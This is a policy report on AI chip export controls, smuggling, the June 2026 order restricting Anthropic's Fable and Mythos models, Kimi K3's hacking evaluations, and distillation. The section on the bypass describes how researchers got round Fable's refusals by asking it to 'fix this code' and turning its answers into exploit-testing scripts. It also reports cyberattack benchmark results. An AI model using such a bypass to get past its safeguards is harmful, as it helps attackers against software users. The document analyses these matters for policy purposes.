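### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up known allegations of missing or diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption was that only a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second method multiplied the estimated number of resellers in China by the amount each one sells. The results were similar, at about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on uncertain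 guesses about what investigators miss.

Two unproven cases account for most of the known total. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

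Trade records add some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large. An earlier study for the think tank CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025).

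Nvidia long said it had no evidence of such diversion. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after its inspectors got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

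Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also said Nvidia follows the rules but can't control where its chips go after it sells them (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Senators from both parties were unconvinced, and they questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had not believed she was a Chinese agent and had never given her confidential information.

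No investigation has publicly found wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that either had committed a crime, and that Nvidia had helped its investigations of other companies (ABC News' *Blanche*, 2026). But he did not rule out charges if evidence emerges (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*, 2026). The department had not formally investigated Huang before President Trump pushed for his return as chief executive in November. According to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), Blanche based his view on the investigations of Super Micro and Megaspeed, and it could change as they continue.

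Nvidia has since introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. The software could show that a customer has moved servers to China, but not who is renting a server that stays in Malaysia.

### How long a limit on computing power lasts

Suppose a leader has k times as much computing power as its rival, and better methods divide the computing needed for a given result by g each year. The rival can match the leader's original result when the requirement has fallen by a factor of k:

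delay in years = log k ÷ log g

If k is 10 and g is 3, the delay is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* quotes Epoch AI research estimating that efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. Doubling every 8 months corresponds to a g of about 2.8. The table uses the whole range of doubling times and takes its values of k from Epoch's other work. A k of 7 is roughly the ratio of American to Chinese computing power since 2022. A k of 14 is the ratio between the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

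| Leader's advantage (k) | Doubling every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 14 | 1.6 years | 2.5 years | 4.4 years |

The efficiency estimate comes from language models released up to 2023, so it may be out of date. If g has risen to 10, a tenfold advantage delays the rival by only one year.

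If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, stopping the smuggling from the beginning would have added less than five months to the delay. It would have made k 1.5 times as large, and the delay grows with the logarithm of k, by 8 months per doubling.

The formula also assumes that the rival's stock of chips stays the same. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the rival's stock grew at that rate too, its effective computing power would grow about 7-fold a year (2.8 × 2.5), and it would overcome a tenfold disadvantage in about 1.2 years.

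If the leader's chips and methods improve at the same rates as the rival's, the leader will still have ten times the rival's effective computing power after those 1.2 years. The rival will have matched the leader's earlier result but will still be behind. A compute limit can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as the ratio holds, but it only delays the rival in reaching any particular capability. That makes it more useful for staying ahead in a military competition than for permanently denying a rival a dangerous capability, such as designing a biological weapon.

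Chinese models trail American ones by less than even 1.2 years. This may be partly because Chinese developers rent chips abroad, concentrate their computing power on a few projects and learn from published research. They can also learn from the outputs of American models. The formula assumes that both sides improve their methods at the same rate, so it overestimates the delay if the rival can copy the leader's results with fewer resources than the leader needed to find them.

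It also leaves out the computing power needed to run a model. A country with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model, which matters if it wants thousands of AI agents to do research or probe computer networks. Justin Lin's complaint suggests this limit already affects Chinese companies.

### The dispute over selling to China

Opponents of sales argue that American chips would remove China's main disadvantage. Nvidia proposed selling China the B30A, a reduced version of its leading chip. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than one with the same performance built from the best American chips. When factories can't meet demand, each chip sold to China may also leave one fewer for buyers elsewhere.

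Supporters of sales worry more that China will stop depending on American technology. Chinese companies that use Nvidia's chips also use its software, and a ban gives them a reason to switch to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* reports that Chinese chips are becoming competitive for running models, though not for training them. Huang has said that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Neither man is neutral, since Huang would profit from sales and McGuire served in the administration that introduced the controls.

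The controls have cost Nvidia money but did not prevent it from growing very fast. After the April 2025 restriction, it took a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip and told investors that it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. But its annual data centre revenue had already risen from $15.0 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $115.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia could sell most of the chips TSMC made for it to other customers, though the loss would hurt more if demand elsewhere weakened.

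For now, the evidence favours the opponents of sales. China restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed it, so its government wanted domestic chips even when American ones were available. Huawei's output is limited by its memory supply, so extra orders would not let it make many more chips this year. The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips should become stronger towards 2030, when Epoch expects Chinese memory production to have narrowed the gap. Huawei could then make more chips if demand rose, and China's progress would depend more on whether it can make advanced processors without ASML's best machines.

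## Export controls on AI models

Chip controls limit how many models a country can train and run, but they are of little use once someone has copied a finished model or can rent it over the internet. The United States has twice tried to extend export law to the models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a rule on model weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreigners, then withdrew the order after 18 days.

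### Copies and services

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, give it to others, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. If the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, customers receive only the model's answers, and the developer can stop serving them.

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an export rule might cover a model's weights, its answers or any use of the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are a definite item that can move between countries. But customers of an online service never receive the weights, so controlling them hardly affects those customers. Such a control mainly restricts transfers to foreign data centres and the work of the developer's foreign staff, who may include the people needed to fix a security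 problem.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Most of the rule concerned chips. It let 18 allies buy advanced chips without the new licences and kept the existing restrictions on countries under an arms embargo, such as China. For most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, it set national quotas of computing power, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls unprecedented.

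The rule also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. According to JD Supra, a company would have needed a licence to send closed weights anywhere in the world if training the model had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. That is about five times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, and about what 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a year at 40 percent of their rated speed. The requirement also applied to some weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology.

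The exceptions were large. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Open weights were exempt, and so were closed weights less powerful than the best open ones. Exempting these weights avoided a mistake of the old encryption rules, which let officials block a product that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere. But a Chinese company could also, in effect, loosen the American control by releasing a strong open-weight model.

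The threshold would also have become outdated quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. To keep covering the same abilities, officials would have had to lower the limit repeatedly, whereas in the 1990s they raised the limits on computers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, so nobody found out how well it worked. The administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The text stayed in the regulations for 18 more months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which did not replace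 it with a new compute threshold for model weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find flaws in their own systems. Fable was for the public, so smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked those that looked like hacking.

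Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

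The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to send either model abroad or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

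In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic could not reliably check users' status while they were using the models, so it switched both off for everyone that night. Online services don't usually ask customers for their nationality, and software that disguises a user's location is cheap, as the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, points out. Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

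On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained under export controls. Mythos was the more dangerous model, but it had a few known customers, while Fable was used by the general public.

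Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the method described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government earlier access before release, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

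### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

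Anthropic's account is very different. The company says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The administration may have had a second reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the order. Nobody has published evidence for the suspicion. If correct, the suspicion would have justified urgent checks on who was using Mythos, but it is a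 weaker reason for withdrawing Fable from the public.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advises the Commerce Department, read the research paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, with several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works. These scripts can show how to exploit the original flaw, but defenders also need them. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

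More than 100 security professionals eventually signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to SC Media. They wrote that models like Mythos were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws.

Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one flaw for which Fable had produced a demonstration attack. All eight, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and the open letter had already made a similar claim. The order took the best available tool away from people repairing software, and if Anthropic is right, attackers could still use other models to get whatever Amazon's method would have given them.

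The government can still argue that it didn't know this on 12 June, and that a short ban was a reasonable precaution while experts checked. The ban also led Anthropic to build the new classifier and make its promises within 18 days. But officials could have told Anthropic exactly what worried them and given it a few days to respond. They also left comparable models from other companies on sale, which is hard to reconcile with a concern about the ability itself. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who generally favours stricter oversight of AI, questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Sacks denied any connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

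### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such letters take effect at once, without a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the bureau require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

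Neither power clearly covers a customer in Canada who types a question. The first concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent him a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asking for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure that the 2018 law requires for the second power.

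The bigger difficulty is whether access to a model counts as an "export". The deemed export rule applies only if a company releases controlled technology, and a release normally reveals something about how the technology works. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release. The bureau followed its 2009 advice on internet computing with similar opinions in 2011 and 2014. The House's remote access bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau lacked authority over such services.

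The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But in a similar case, the export rules don't count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

The other possible reply is that some of the model's answers may be exports. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might count, as Rozenshtein suggests. This is a better argument, but it supports blocking certain answers, which Fable's classifiers were already supposed to do. It doesn't easily justify banning foreigners from using the model to write a letter or summarise a contract.

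Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, before a court could decide whether ordinary access to a model counts as an export. Existing law mostly suggests that it does not. Congress could change that by passing the remote access bill, but a ban on using a model might face the same free speech objections that weakened the encryption controls.

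### The allies' reaction

The order treated Britain and Japan the same as Russia. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that serious risks could justify restrictions but objected that they should not discriminate against trusted partners.

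At a meeting in France that week, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The scheme would make a future order less damaging, but the United States could still remove a country from it.

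A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the allies more reason to complain. It required American security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depended on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week later the government made Anthropic disable an AI system that allied governments depended on.

Before the order, the European Commission had already proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the order strengthened an existing policy. Fear of American control also helped produce rivals to GPS. A rival to Mythos would be harder to build than those in one respect, because it would need constant replacement to stay competitive. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries can train such models. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and run open-weight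 models on their own computers, since no foreign government can withdraw a copy they already have.

### Early government access, or licensing?

President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to AI models on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter. The opening section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order requires security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A developer may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners. An earlier plan reportedly allowed 90 days, which the White House shortened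 after industry lobbying.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A president probably couldn't have created a general licensing system by order anyway. Just Security argues that such a system would need authority from Congress, and that the order doesn't cite any.

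Critics think the government has created a licensing system in practice. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's framework as voluntary "in name only". It also reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November officials were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information (2026).

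A company that ignores the executive order commits no legal offence, but the Commerce letter showed that it might face a recall. A recall harms a company far more than a 30-day wait, so even a small chance of one gives it a strong reason to cooperate. For a company with many foreign customers, this makes the order close to a licensing requirement.

The June order also lacks features that make licensing tolerable for companies. Licence applicants can ordinarily read the criteria and expect to sell their product if they meet them. Anthropic had let American and British evaluators test Fable's safeguards before release, but still received the order three days after launch. On 10 June, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. Supporters of strict regulation could therefore object that the order followed no fixed standard, while opponents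 could object that it restricted a product at all.

### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

Export controls on American models are useful only while foreigners can't get equally good models elsewhere. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to let anyone download them by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report the main results.

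One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. In the most serious kind of attack, the attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The other test uses a simulated company network, where getting from first entry to full control takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

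| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that led to the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The ExploitBench result is strong evidence of a gap. If Kimi K3 could carry out the most serious attack on even a tenth of such flaws, it would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of failing on all 41 (0.9⁴¹). The network result is less certain, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

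An attacker can also try more than once. Suppose Kimi K3's true rate is 10 percent and each attempt is independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

That is about the same as a single attempt by the strongest closed models. Attempts are also cheap. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that a full run of a similar simulated attack by one of the best public models cost about £65. A real defender might notice the early failures and block later attempts, since current models tend to be easy to detect. But for poorly defended networks, the practical gap between open and closed models is smaller than it appears in the table. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

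The evaluators switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison measured maximum abilities. Ordinary customers of a closed model would get less help with an attack, so the gap is even narrower for them.

The results partly support both sides of the June argument. The best closed models could do things that no open-weight model could, so restricting access to them had some purpose. But the disputed work with Fable was well within the abilities of an open-weight model. Moussouris had predicted in June that many foreign and open models would match Fable and Mythos within months. By late July, Kimi K3 had improved on its open-weight predecessors but had not caught up with the leading closed models.

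American export law can't recall a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, but access to chips still limits who can run it. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A single copy therefore needs about 20 of these chips, or ten if the user compresses the weights to half a byte each. A criminal group could rent that many. A government that wants to run 10,000 copies at once needs a very large data centre, which chip controls can make much harder to build.

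### Distillation

A foreign developer can also learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the closed model many questions, discards poor answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers by contract from using distillation to build competing models, but the method itself is not illegal.

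The answers can cost very little. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each (tokens are the words and word fragments that models produce) would contain two billion tokens and cost $50,000 at $25 per million tokens. The developer still has to pay for training and needs a good model to start with, but it can avoid many of the expensive experiments the leader ran to learn how to produce those answers.

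On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that an unnamed American official considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

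The Chinese defence is correct about distillation as a technique but doesn't address the complaint, which is about using it on a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms. The American estimate of how much distillation matters is harder to check. Outsiders can't see most companies' training data, and a model may resemble Claude or ChatGPT partly because it learned from text that ordinary users of those models posted online. Chinese laboratories also publish good methods of their own, so they would clearly have made some of this progress without distillation.

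The June order wasn't a useful test of export controls on AI models, because it lasted only 18 days and left other strong American models available, including Anthropic's earlier ones. Moussouris wrote in early July that the order had not slowed Chinese developers, but any effect would have taken months to appear.

Developers can protect a few dangerous abilities from distillation better than they can protect general ones. When Fable's classifiers block a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, so someone trying to distil Fable gets the weaker model's answer. But developers can't block every useful programming answer without ruining the product, and a model that learns to repair software from those answers also learns something about how to break it.

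Closing suspicious accounts helps only if the developer can recognise them, and a company that wants a million answers can spread its questions over many accounts or buy access through an intermediary in another country. Stricter identity checks would make this harder. They would also let a developer cut off customers in one country without cutting off everyone else, which Anthropic could not do in June. But legitimate users would have to prove who they are, and some would choose a model they can download instead.
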